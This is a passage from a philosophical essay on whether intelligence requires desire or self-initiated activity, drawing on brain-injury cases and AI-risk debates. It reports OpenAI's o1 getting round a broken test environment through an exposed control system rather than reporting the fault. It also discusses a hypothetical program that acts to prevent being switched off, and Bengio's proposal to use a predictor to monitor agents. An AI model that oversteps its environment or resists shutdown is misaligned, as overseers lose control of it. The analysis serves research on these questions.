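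Lee also argues, in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), that without self-replication there would be no objective way to decide whether a solution was intelligent. That may be true of some decisions, such as whether to sell a house, where the clever choice depends on what the owner wants. But a mathematical proof is valid or invalid no matter who needs it. Lee's definition also fits Isaac Newton poorly. Newton had no children, and his work on gravity did nothing obvious to replicate his genes, but it is among the best examples of intelligence. Lee could reply that Newton's brain evolved because brains like it had helped earlier people to reproduce. That explains where Newton's intelligence came from, but not why a machine with the same abilities and a different history would lack it.

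Meadows agrees with much of this but draws a different conclusion. His essay in Deep Dish argues that a language model has no "skin in the game". A body has to keep its temperature, blood pressure and glucose within certain limits, and it acts when they drift. A language model has nothing like that to maintain, and its mistakes don't threaten its existence. It can play the part of someone who wants something, but Meadows thinks it only reflects the agency of its designers and users. He concludes that a language model isn't an agent, though he still calls ChatGPT very intelligent.

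That division seems better, because having something at stake doesn't make anyone better at solving problems. A grandmaster is as good at chess in a friendly game as in a title match, though she may not try as hard. Engineers can also easily give a machine something to defend, for example by building a robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery runs low. That may make the robot a little more like an animal, but it won't make it better at algebra.

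### A timer that launches a program

Suppose an engineer sets a timer to launch a program at three every morning. The program measures the water behind a dam and calculates whether to open the gates. Nobody prompts it, but the program doesn't seem to start itself, because the timer would go off whatever data the program had. If the engineer moves the timer inside the computer's case, the start comes from within the system, but the program is no more intelligent than before.

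Barandiaran and colleagues would say that neither version acts by itself. They hold that an agent drives itself as a whole, and that one part setting off the rest doesn't count. But parts of the human body do this too. An internal clock wakes people in the morning whether or not they have a reason to get up, and it would be strange to conclude that nothing they do afterwards is self-initiated.

It is more useful to ask what the start depends on. Suppose the engineer rewrites the program so that after each check it sets the time of its next run. The water is at 8 metres and rising by 10 centimetres an hour, and the danger level is 10 metres. At that rate the water would reach the danger level in 20 hours, so the program sets the timer for half that time, 10 hours. If the water were rising by 40 centimetres an hour, the program would set the timer for two and a half hours. The timer still triggers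 each run, but the timing now depends on what the program found in its last check. Under the working definition, this means the start depends much more on the system's own states.

Chai and Railton describe a real machine of about this kind, a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room, sets off from time to time to check for dust, and turns itself on or off accordingly. They are willing to call it a very limited agent. A motion-activated light switch has a much weaker claim to being an agent, because it always responds the same way to the same trigger.

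Someone could object that the engineer's code caused all of this, so the program never started anything. In *Whence Machine Volition?*, the computer scientist Robin Hill raises a similar question about Turing machines, the simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine consists of symbols on a tape, a set of states, and rules for moving between them. If an act of will were one of the states or data on the tape, something else would have had to put it there. A random change couldn't be an act of will either, because it wouldn't be deliberate. Hill concludes that no part of the model explains where a want could come from.

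But a search of the brain would probably end in the same way. A nerve cell fires because other cells have affected it, and if it sometimes fires at random, that isn't deliberate. If nothing with an outside cause counts as self-initiated, then people don't initiate anything, and the idle superintelligence does no worse than they do by this standard.

The philosopher Helen Steward would deny that people and machines are in the same position. In her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, she argues that animals are self-movers. When a dog gets up and crosses the room, it settles at that moment whether its body will move. If earlier events had already made the movement inevitable, the dog would have had nothing to settle. So she concludes that if animals really act, the past doesn't determine everything that happens. She doesn't think chance is enough for agency. An agent must also have some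 kind of point of view and at least simple states such as wanting or perceiving, a description that fits a dog much better than an amoeba.

If Steward is right, an ordinary program never initiates anything, because its code and inputs fix what it does next. But this wouldn't make it any less intelligent. Two machines could solve all the same problems even if the past fully determined every step the first one took and left some of the second one's steps open. Under Steward's condition, perhaps only the second could be an agent, but that is no reason to think it is better at solving problems.

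### Evidence of intelligence or part of it

If self-initiated activity were enough for intelligence, an amoeba would be intelligent. So would the heart's pacemaker cells, which start each beat without a signal from the brain. Noë might agree that an amoeba is intelligent, but hardly anyone would say the same of pacemaker cells.

Examinations and intelligence tests let people show intelligence by solving problems that somebody else chose, which counts against the view that intelligence requires self-initiated activity. A defender of that view could say that the candidates initiate activity in the rest of their lives, and that the test only samples an ability they also use elsewhere. That is true of people, but it doesn't explain what the ability would lack in someone who used it only in examinations.

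If someone connected Kaplan's machine to a clock that sent it the message "Do something useful" every hour, the machine would work all day without any person asking. If starting work without being asked were part of intelligence, adding the clock would have made the superintelligence more intelligent.

The claim is more plausible if self-initiated activity is a *mark* of intelligence rather than a *component* of it. A component is part of the definition, as having three sides is part of the definition of a triangle. A mark is evidence, as a fever is evidence of infection, though people can have either one without the other.

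How strongly self-initiated activity indicates intelligence depends on how often less intelligent things show it too. Suppose nine in ten intelligent animals explore new objects without any reward, while only three in ten less intelligent animals do. Seeing an animal explore would then triple the odds that it was one of the intelligent ones. But suppose half of all machines, clever or simple, start by themselves, because a timer is easy to add. Seeing a machine start by itself would then leave the odds that it was clever unchanged.

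We also don't need this kind of evidence from a machine that understands language, because we can give it a hard new problem, as in Section 4.

### Choosing which problems to solve

A better version of the objection is that what may matter is working out which problems are worth solving, not starting without a request. Many people can finish a piece of research once someone has set it up, but fewer can see what needs doing. That looks like a separate and broad ability, and a machine without it couldn't solve an important kind of problem.

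A machine that only answers questions could still be good at choosing which problems to work on. Someone could ask it which unsolved problem in medicine would be most useful to work on next, and a good answer would require knowledge of diseases, what researchers have tried and what they could afford to try. The person would supply the request, and perhaps the aim of saving lives, but the machine would choose the problem.

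Programs can also invent problems without any sign of caring about them. POET, which Jeff Clune and others at Uber's AI laboratory described in 2019, generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains the walkers to cross them. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. People wrote this rule, but they don't pick the individual courses. POET is very narrow, but it shows that a program can invent problems without deciding for itself when to run.

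Chai and Railton give the best reason to think that waiting for requests is a disadvantage. They argue that intelligence and agency evolved together, because an animal that acts finds out where its expectations were wrong. "Inquiry is a form of agency," they write. A machine can get much of this benefit from requests, as AlphaZero did from a game it never chose to play. But a machine that only responds to requests will have fewer chances to discover that it should be looking at something else.

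Suppose Kaplan's machine could predict from public measurements that a certain dam will fail on Thursday. If it runs only when asked a question, and nobody asks about the dam, it will never make the prediction. A single question would be enough, but someone has to suspect that there is something to ask about.

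## People who keep their intelligence but stop acting unprompted

Some people with brain damage resemble a hypothetical idle superintelligence in that they can sit for hours doing nothing, even though they are fully conscious and able to move. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that they often describe their minds as completely blank, yet many can do maths, sing a song or recall memories when someone prompts them.

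Neurologists call this *auto-activation deficit*. It is also known as psychic akinesia or *athymhormia*, a word two French psychiatrists coined in 1922 from the Greek for mood and impulse. The usual cause is damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. These include the striatum, which receives signals from the frontal cortex, and the pallidum, which sends signals back to the cortex through the thalamus.

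### Laplane's patients and others like them

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described the first modern case in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). The patient was a young man who had had brain damage since a wasp sting in 1968. He had strong compulsions and a "mental vacuum", without the anxiety or doubt that usually comes with compulsions. Their second patient, who had carbon monoxide poisoning, did nothing unprompted but acted properly when told to. Scans showed damage to the pallidum on both sides of his brain.

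*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) reviews these cases and adds some of Habib's own. He explains that Laplane's group thought the brain had a separate system for starting thoughts and actions, because the wasp-sting patient's muscles and intellect seemed to work well once he started. The group later described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual function. These patients also had some of the problems that follow frontal lobe damage, and brain scans of seven of them showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex.

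Another French team, Ali-Chérif and colleagues, saw three more people with carbon monoxide poisoning. One was a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her on a bench in a Corsican village one morning to rest before going home. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time she lay down under a beach umbrella, stayed there after the shade had moved off her, and got badly sunburnt.

One of Habib's patients was a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Small strokes had damaged the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, on both sides of his brain. Over seven years of appointments, he never started a conversation. He would sit silent and still until the neurologist asked the first question, then answer briefly and appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about before that, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.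 He wasn't sad or bored, and he still did some of his teaching.

The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. People taking the test have to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the examiner tells them only whether each choice is right or wrong. After 50 attempts the professor hadn't found the first rule.

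He may have lost some of his reasoning ability, or he may have been able to judge a rule but not come up with one to try. Either way, he could no longer solve some problems he would presumably have solved before, so on the working definition he had kept most of his intelligence but not all of it.

### Ability and initiative can recover separately

Two other patients suggest that initiative and reasoning are separate abilities, though the professor's poor result might suggest they are one. Habib describes a 58-year-old travelling salesman who had small strokes on both sides of the thalamus. At first he had severe inertia and trouble with memory and abstract reasoning. The memory and reasoning problems gradually disappeared over 12 months, but the inertia did not.

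The opposite happened to LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whom Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) followed for three years in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*. A heroin overdose had stopped his circulation and left him in a coma for 15 days. When he woke up, he neither spoke nor did anything unless someone stimulated him, and he reported complete mental emptiness. By the third year he was choosing films to watch, going shopping regularly and having dreams again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the 15-month assessment. His other test results hardly changed:

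| | 15 months | 36 months | Average for healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattis dementia rating scale | 124 | 127 | 140 |
| Raven's matrices (abstract reasoning) | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| Words recalled after a delay | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Rules found in a card sorting test | 2 | 3 | 5 |

LD's inertia could explain some of his early results, because at four months it was so severe that he completed only part of the tests. It is a much weaker explanation for his results at three years, when most of his drive had returned but he still struggled to plan complex activities.

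The salesman and LD suggest that reasoning and initiative probably don't depend on a single brain mechanism, since each can fail while the other still works. Riveros and colleagues link initiative to the lower part of the basal ganglia, which LD's injury had mostly spared, and planning to the upper part, which it had damaged heavily. They cite two earlier patients who fit this pattern. One, with damage to the lower pallidum, had lost drive but could still plan. The other, with damage to the upper pallidum, had the reverse problem.

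This evidence comes from a few people, and LD's injury also affected other parts of his brain. Doctors are more likely to write about a patient whose inertia contrasts sharply with their intellect than about one with a mix of milder impairments.

Habib gives further evidence that initiative depends on a circuit rather than a single spot in the brain. One of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus and, several years later, a second in the left-sided fibres connecting the frontal lobe to the striatum. The inertia appeared only after the second stroke. Presumably an intact circuit on one side had been enough to keep the patient active.

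### Squeezing a grip for money

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared 13 people with auto-activation deficit to 13 people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease to find out what had gone wrong in the first group. Parkinson's is a useful comparison because it reduces dopamine in the striatum and often causes apathy too.

Everyone squeezed a hand grip under two conditions. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so gives a rough measure of emotional arousal.

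The two groups responded similarly to instructions, and their skin responded similarly to the different sums of money. The people with Parkinson's squeezed harder when more money was at stake, but the people with auto-activation deficit did not. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the brain damage had disconnected movement from the evaluation of rewards.

This suggests that the patients weren't simply weak or unable to follow the task, and that larger sums still mattered to them. But skin conductance can't distinguish pleasure from other kinds of arousal. The similarity between the two groups also doesn't show that either responded normally, since Parkinson's may have dulled the comparison group's reactions too.

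### A man who couldn't be bothered

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a single patient in more detail. KD was a 41-year-old man who had been outgoing until strokes damaged his pallidum on both sides. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, but when he moved to a new flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent most days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. His IQ was normal, and he didn't meet the criteria for depression.

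The researchers gave him a game based on traffic lights. He watched a light go from red to amber to green and then had to look at a target as quickly as possible. The reward in pence for looking *t* milliseconds after the green light was:

R = 150 × e^(−t/100)

A look after 50 milliseconds therefore earned 91p, but one after 250 milliseconds earned only 12p. People take about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so anyone who waited for green missed the large rewards. To win more, a player had to guess when the light would change and risk a 10p fine for moving too soon.

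Healthy volunteers made 42% of their eye movements early, either before the green light or too soon after it to be a reaction. KD made only 8% early. A second game had no fines and paid for fast looks to only one side of the screen. Volunteers were 13 milliseconds faster towards the side that paid, while KD was equally fast in both directions. This makes it less likely that he held back in the first game only because he feared losing money.

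KD then took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. An hour after one dose, his early responses in the traffic-light game rose from 14% in the first 100 trials to 43% in the last 100, and in the other game he became 27 milliseconds faster towards the side that paid. After months of treatment, he spent four weeks off the drug and lost most of these gains. He next took ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. His average winnings rose from 14p a trial before any treatment to 27p, as much as the best healthy volunteer won. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range. He also talked more spontaneously and found a job.

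Practice can't easily explain KD's improvement, since his performance got worse when he stopped levodopa, and healthy volunteers who repeated the games without the drug didn't improve. But Adam and colleagues describe no placebo treatment for KD, so his expectations may have contributed. Dopamine drugs also don't help everyone with this condition. LD took up to 750 mg of levodopa a day with no visible effect.

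In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (2016), Muhammed, Manohar and colleagues tested the idea on 40 people with Parkinson's by measuring their eye movements and pupil size. They too found that apathy was associated with a weaker response to rewards, and that dopamine could change this response.

Adam and colleagues describe KD as insensitive to reward, whereas Schmidt and colleagues think that their patients valued rewards but that this didn't affect how hard they squeezed. These descriptions may be compatible, because KD's games measured only what he did. He would have played the same way whether he didn't care about the money or cared but this had no effect on his eye movements. Dundon, Rizor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Incentive valence differentially engages open- and closed-loop basal ganglia circuits* that it is still unclear which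 circuits carry the effect of incentives to movement.

There is evidence against another explanation, that everything feels like too much effort to these patients. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, studied people whose use of the drug methcathinone had damaged the pallidum and a nearby structure. The participants had to decide whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. Effort put them off as much as it put off other people, but rewards attracted them less.

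### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes between *liking* something (getting pleasure from it) and *wanting* it (feeling drawn to it). He judges what rats like partly from their faces, because they lick their lips when they taste sugar. Rats with almost no dopamine still lick their lips, but they don't go and get food, and they starve unless someone feeds them. Conversely, some people with addictions feel strongly drawn to a drug they no longer enjoy.

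The patients seem to have lost much of their wanting. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, never asked to eat, even after more than 24 hours without food. KD's improvement on dopamine drugs also fits Berridge's theory, since the main change was that KD started to pursue things.

It is harder to tell whether they had lost liking too. The police officer ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his old favourites, so his tastes had changed as well as his appetite. The professor said he did things "without any liking or enthusiasm". *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* lists a loss of pleasure among the usual symptoms. Berridge considers the lower part of the pallidum necessary for a normal reaction to sweet tastes, so damage there could affect both liking and wanting.

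The professor still had some idea of what he should do, however much desire or pleasure he had lost. He forced himself to get up in the morning, did things because he felt he ought to, and ate "by principle".

### Whether the patients have any desires left

Whether eating by principle involves a desire depends on the theory of desire. The professor wanted to eat if a desire is a disposition to do what one believes will bring something about, but not if wanting to eat requires being attracted by the prospect of food.

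Some people with related conditions do have desires. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes adynamia, a broader problem with starting and finishing activities. People with adynamia often talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but can't get themselves to begin.

*Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (2013) found that, of 13 people with auto-activation deficit, six had a completely blank mind when awake, one had a partly blank mind, and six still had thoughts of their own. When the researchers woke the patients from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, four of the 13 reported something going through their minds, compared with 92% of healthy people. Two of those four had reported a blank mind during the day. Their dreams were short and unemotional, but they show that a person who seems unable to start a thought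 when awake can still have unprompted mental activity.

Compulsions are another exception to idleness. One of Laplane's first two patients felt an "absolute necessity" to keep counting until he reached a multiple of nine. Nobody had asked him to count, and he had nothing to gain from it. If feeling that you must do something is a kind of wanting, this patient had at least one want.

These people are therefore better examples of minds that hardly ever start anything than of minds without desires. The idle superintelligence is also supposed to start almost nothing.

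### Acquiring intelligence and keeping it

The professor learned his subject while he was eager enough to get up for it before dawn. His case shows that someone can lose most of their motivation and keep most of what they know, but not that someone who had never been motivated could have learned it. A person who learned to read because they loved stories can still read a tax form after they stop caring about stories, but a child who never cared about anything written might not have learned to read at all.

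KD's results give some reason to think that motivation matters for learning. Over the first session of the traffic-light game, healthy volunteers increased their early responses from about 31% to 45%, whereas KD's stayed at 7% or 8%. He may not have discovered that early responses paid better, or he may have known and not bothered to act on it. People with adynamia also have trouble learning ways to cope with their condition and using the skills that therapists teach them.

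A machine might not need motivation to learn to think, because its developers can choose what it learns. But studying brain-injured adults can't confirm this, since they all learned to think while they still wanted things.

### How the cases bear on the two arguments

One premise of the argument in Section 5 is that beliefs about facts and means don't produce desires by themselves. These cases seem to support it. KD presumably knew that he could get money by claiming benefit, but he didn't act on that knowledge.

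Thomas Nagel, who thought beliefs could motivate people without an earlier desire, could reply that the damage had broken the connection between belief and motivation. A lamp that stays dark after someone cuts its wire doesn't show that the switch never controlled it. The professor might support Nagel, since his belief that he ought to eat seemed to move him without any appetite. A follower of Hume would say that he must have had a calm desire to stay healthy or do his duty. The cases can't settle this disagreement, and they aren't evidence for or against the other premise, the definition of intelligence.

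The cases challenge the claim, discussed in Section 6, that a mind must want something to have the standards it needs for reasoning, but they don't refute it. The professor's appropriate answers would refute it if he wanted nothing when he gave them, but he may have wanted to be polite or to do what the neurologist expected. His answers show only that reasoning doesn't need enthusiasm, or a wish strong enough to make someone start a conversation.

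The same patients also partly support the objection. When nobody asked them anything, many of them stopped acting and apparently stopped thinking too. Prompts could get them started again, but Ali-Chérif and colleagues found that an activity tended to stop unless someone kept it going. The travelling salesman got dressed when the hospital staff encouraged him, then went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. An idle superintelligence would have to work through a long proof after a single request, but many of these patients would need someone to keep asking.

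## Whether greater ability brings wanting with it

A machine that had to work for weeks on one request couldn't rely on repeated prompting the way many of the patients in Section 8 did. It would need to notice for itself when something had gone wrong and get back on course. Some AI researchers think that anything able to do this already wants something. They accept that intelligence and wanting are distinct in principle, but expect them to arrive together in practice.

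### Soares's argument from long tasks

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made this argument in 2023. AI systems were then bad at long projects, such as large engineering jobs or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, and they didn't seem to want much either. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can foresee.
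2. No plan can include a response to every obstacle in advance.
3. So a system that finishes such tasks must notice when it is off course and find another way to the same outcome.
4. Steering back to the same outcome, whatever gets in the way, is wanting that outcome "in the behaviorist sense".
5. So a system that can finish such tasks wants something in this sense.

Arithmetic supports the second step. If a project has 20 stages and each has three possible outcomes, a complete plan needs a branch for each of about 3.5 billion sequences of events. Real projects also produce surprises that no plan would list.

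Soares illustrated the fourth step with an example he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

This kind of wanting is close to having a goal under Section 1's working definition, and it doesn't require a desire in Section 3's sense. An amoeba that keeps following a rolling cyst wants the cyst in this sense, though a few obstacles are enough to stop it. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree and claims that a system will have more of it as it gets better at long tasks.

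He also claimed that the system needn't want what its developers trained it to want. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. In a small-scale example from AI, designers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game, and the program learned to run to the right instead. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents pursued in new ones.

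### Who has the want

Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied that a system can be good at saying which action would best bring about X without wanting X. If it answers equally well when tested with Y instead, it is just good at working out which actions lead to which results. The user could finish a long project by following its advice and asking again when something went wrong.

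Christiano accepted that someone could define wanting so that this system wants X. But then the user can change what it wants by changing the question. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a kind of wanting that people can't easily change or test for, and he thought Soares's argument was persuasive in large part because it switched between these two meanings of wanting.

One reply is that the user and the system together still steer towards X, and so would a program that kept asking the system for the next step and carried out the answers. That seems right, but a question-answering system could be the cleverest part of something that wants X without itself wanting X, just as a company can pursue a plan for decades even if none of its employees cares about it.

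Another reply is that Christiano changed the subject. Soares accepts that a system can plan for X without wanting X, but he asks whether it can do so without wanting anything at all. Someone who answers a hard question usually has a reason for doing so. This returns to the dispute in Section 6 over whether following a standard counts as wanting something. If it does, even a proof-finding program wants a proof while it runs, though that want is very limited.

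One critic tried to make the disagreement testable. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop, and an 85% chance that, if so, a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that nobody knew how to measure how tool-like a system is. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks, but that doesn't settle the argument, because Soares and Christiano both expected this to be possible and disagreed about whether wanting would come with it.

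### Yudkowsky and Soares on training

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on how training works. Developers give a model many hard problems and strengthen whatever led to success. Looking for another way often leads to success and giving up rarely does, so training should strengthen a general tendency to keep going, even if no developer intended it.

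In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer and read a secret file, but the computer had failed to start. Instead of reporting this, o1 found a control system that someone had left exposed, and used it to launch a new copy of the computer with a command to print the file.

This is good evidence of persistence, because the model overcame an obstacle the testers hadn't planned, by a route they hadn't planned either. But it was trying to get the file they had told it to get. The example therefore supports the view that training for success produces the steering Soares described. It is weaker evidence that the steering will continue when there is no task, or turn towards something nobody asked for.

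### Tools and agents

A different argument is that people will build systems that act for themselves even if they don't have to. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI could work as a tool. Google Maps, for instance, calculates the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay that tools like this would lose out to agents.

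The first is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. If a job takes 1,000 steps and someone spends one minute approving each, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours. A company that lets its system act without approval will finish sooner and pay less.

The second is that agents should become more intelligent. Learning involves choices, such as which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. A system that makes these choices well will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever data it gets. This resembles Chai and Railton's point in Section 7 that an animal discovers by acting that some of its expectations were wrong.

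Branwen was right about the direction of the industry. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading AI companies are now trying to build agents that can plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. But the competition he described rewards systems for completing the tasks customers give them. A delivery firm gains from a van that can find its own way around a closed road, but loses if the van chooses its own destination.

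AI Impacts makes a similar point about the limits of the economic pressure. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly tends to do damage, buyers will want something less single-minded. Someone might be able to build a useful house-tidying robot from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". The robot would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so or try to improve itself.

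A robot like that would probably fail the first time something happened that its designers hadn't planned for, which is Soares's point. The example shows that some useful work can be done with little wanting, but not that a new vaccine can be found that way.

### Whether competition rules out a mind with no values

In 2026 a writer on an AI forum took the argument about competition much further. He argued against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, at least in a strong form, saying that an intelligence that reflects on itself and keeps improving wouldn't keep a thin goal it happened to pick up in training. It might do so in a universe with no competitors, but he thought no agent could keep an arbitrarily stupid goal while becoming superintelligent and winning a contest with other agents for control of the future. He wanted to rule out a superintelligence with "a total absence of value".

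One critic objected that the argument moved between claiming that a superintelligence *can't* keep a stupid goal and claiming only that we shouldn't *expect* it to. The second claim is much weaker, and the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible.

The critic also asked readers to imagine sincerely trying to keep making diamonds as they became more intelligent. They would have to revise their idea of a diamond as they learned more physics, but they could still do something recognisable as making diamonds. The critic suspected that the writer valued intelligence for its own sake, and so regarded any mind devoted to something else as worthless. The writer replied that his essay had already dealt with most of these points.

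The critic seems right about diamonds. An agent that wants only diamonds has a strong reason to beat its rivals, since losing would mean fewer diamonds. Competition selects for agents that are good at winning, and a stupid goal can motivate an agent to win just as much as a noble one can.

Competition is a bigger problem for a mind with no goals than for one with stupid goals. An idle superintelligence that had to defend its own computers would lose them to the first rival that wanted them. But it wouldn't have to defend them if people found it useful. Wheat covers a large part of the world because farmers plant it and pull up its competitors. So competition may rule out an idle mind that has to survive by itself, but not one that people maintain.

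### Shah on coherent choices

Some people expect goals to follow from consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. Starting with a pear, it pays for an orange, then an apple, then a pear again, and ends up with the fruit it started with but three pence poorer. Given a few further conditions, an agent that avoids all such losses must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't waste resources this obviously, so it would look like a utility maximiser, and therefore like something with goals.

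Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that the conclusion doesn't follow, because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. He gave the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. In general, let π be any rule for choosing actions, and let h be a complete history of everything that happens. Then define:

U(h) = 1 if every action the agent takes in h is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

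An agent that follows π gets the highest possible utility. Under π, the robot twitches, and Kaplan's machine does nothing until someone asks a question, then answers it. Both are coherent in this sense, so coherence can't show that a machine will want anything more than the twitching robot does. The utility function would fit whatever the agent did, so it is as uninformative as the desire Dennett attributed to the lectern in Section 2.

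Consistency limits how an agent can pursue what it cares about, but it does not give the agent anything to care about. The obvious objection is that the argument was about preferences between things in the world, such as fruit and money, not preferences between histories of one's own actions. An agent that cares about money and loses it for nothing has certainly gone wrong, but this objection assumes that the agent cares about money.

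Inconsistent systems may not become consistent either. AI Impacts imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It notices that something is wrong with how it values oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. This leaves it just as inconsistent as before, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet now values pears and bananas equally.

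### Playing to win and wanting to play

Drexler, who sees AI as a resource rather than a creature, points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. AlphaZero's training strengthened moves that led to wins. It never rewarded AlphaZero for starting a game, finding an opponent or objecting when a game was stopped, because its only possible actions were moves within a game.

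This may depend on how little the program knows. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. Suppose its designers also have it consider the possibility that someone switches it off, which would lose it the game, and an action that prevents this. Even a very simple program will then choose that action. It still doesn't want to play, since it wouldn't start a game, but during a game its goal now gives it a reason to interfere with people.

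So an assigned goal can lead to behaviour that looks like an urge to survive. We can often tell such behaviour from a real urge by changing the assignment. If the machine defends itself during a game it must win, but lets people switch it off when told to lose, the defence came from the assignment. If it defends itself whatever its instructions, survival is a goal of its own.

It helps to separate three things that researchers might find in an AI system:

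- An *assigned goal* comes with the task and changes when the task does.
- A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, which may or may not affect what the system does.
- A *drive* pushes the system towards the same thing across many tasks, whether or not anyone assigned it.

Soares's argument gives good reason to expect capable systems to pursue assigned goals persistently, but much less reason to expect them to have drives, because a system can steer firmly towards one outcome today and a different one tomorrow. A good taxi driver gets round every traffic jam on the way to the station without any lasting wish to be there. But she has other reasons for driving, and Soares would say that a machine capable of equally varied work will probably have something comparable.

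### Bengio's predictor without goals

If ability doesn't have to bring drives with it, someone should be able to design a very capable system that has none. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed a design called *Scientist AI*. They think AI developers have unnecessarily copied agency from people along with intelligence. They want to keep the intelligence, in a system that explains what it observes and doesn't act.

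Scientist AI would have two parts. The first, a *world model*, produces theories to explain the data and estimates how likely each theory is to be true. The second, an *inference machine*, uses these theories and estimates to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. If one theory has a probability of 0.7 and gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and the only other theory has a probability of 0.3 and gives it a 20% chance, the overall probability that it will work is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The design is a practical counterpart to the ideal predictor in Section 4, which also works without any reward.

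The proposal also addresses the objection that a predictor can only observe. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can use its probabilities to work out which experiment would best distinguish between its theories, and a person could then decide whether to run it. They also want to use Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that each action an agent proposed would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

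Bengio and colleagues take seriously the possibility that agency will develop unintentionally. A forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a candidate will win, the prediction might help the candidate win, and a system that learned to exploit this would be acting on the world to make its predictions come true. They suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also set the training objective in advance, so that it doesn't depend on what happens after the system answers. Training should have only one best solution, the correct probabilities, and they expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it.

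This design is still a plan and hasn't yet produced a superintelligence. Soares might also object that answering a hard enough question takes the same kind of thinking as steering. To design a working fusion power plant, the system would have to foresee obstacles and revise the plant's design to avoid them, even if it did all of this before giving its answer. Bengio and colleagues can accept this. Predicting what an agent would do, or what a plan would lead to, involves representing goals, but they hold that a system can model agents without being one, just as a biologist can predict what a fox will do without wanting to eat a hen.

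The harder problem is that anyone with access to Scientist AI could write a short program that queried it for the most promising next step towards some goal and then carried out that step. The program and Scientist AI would together make an agent, and Branwen's argument suggests that somebody would build one for commercial reasons. So the proposal supports the claim that a goalless intelligence is possible more than the claim that we should expect one.

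### Preferences that become more consistent

Several recent studies have tested what happens in AI systems as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to pick the one they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first.

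Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as uncertain, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

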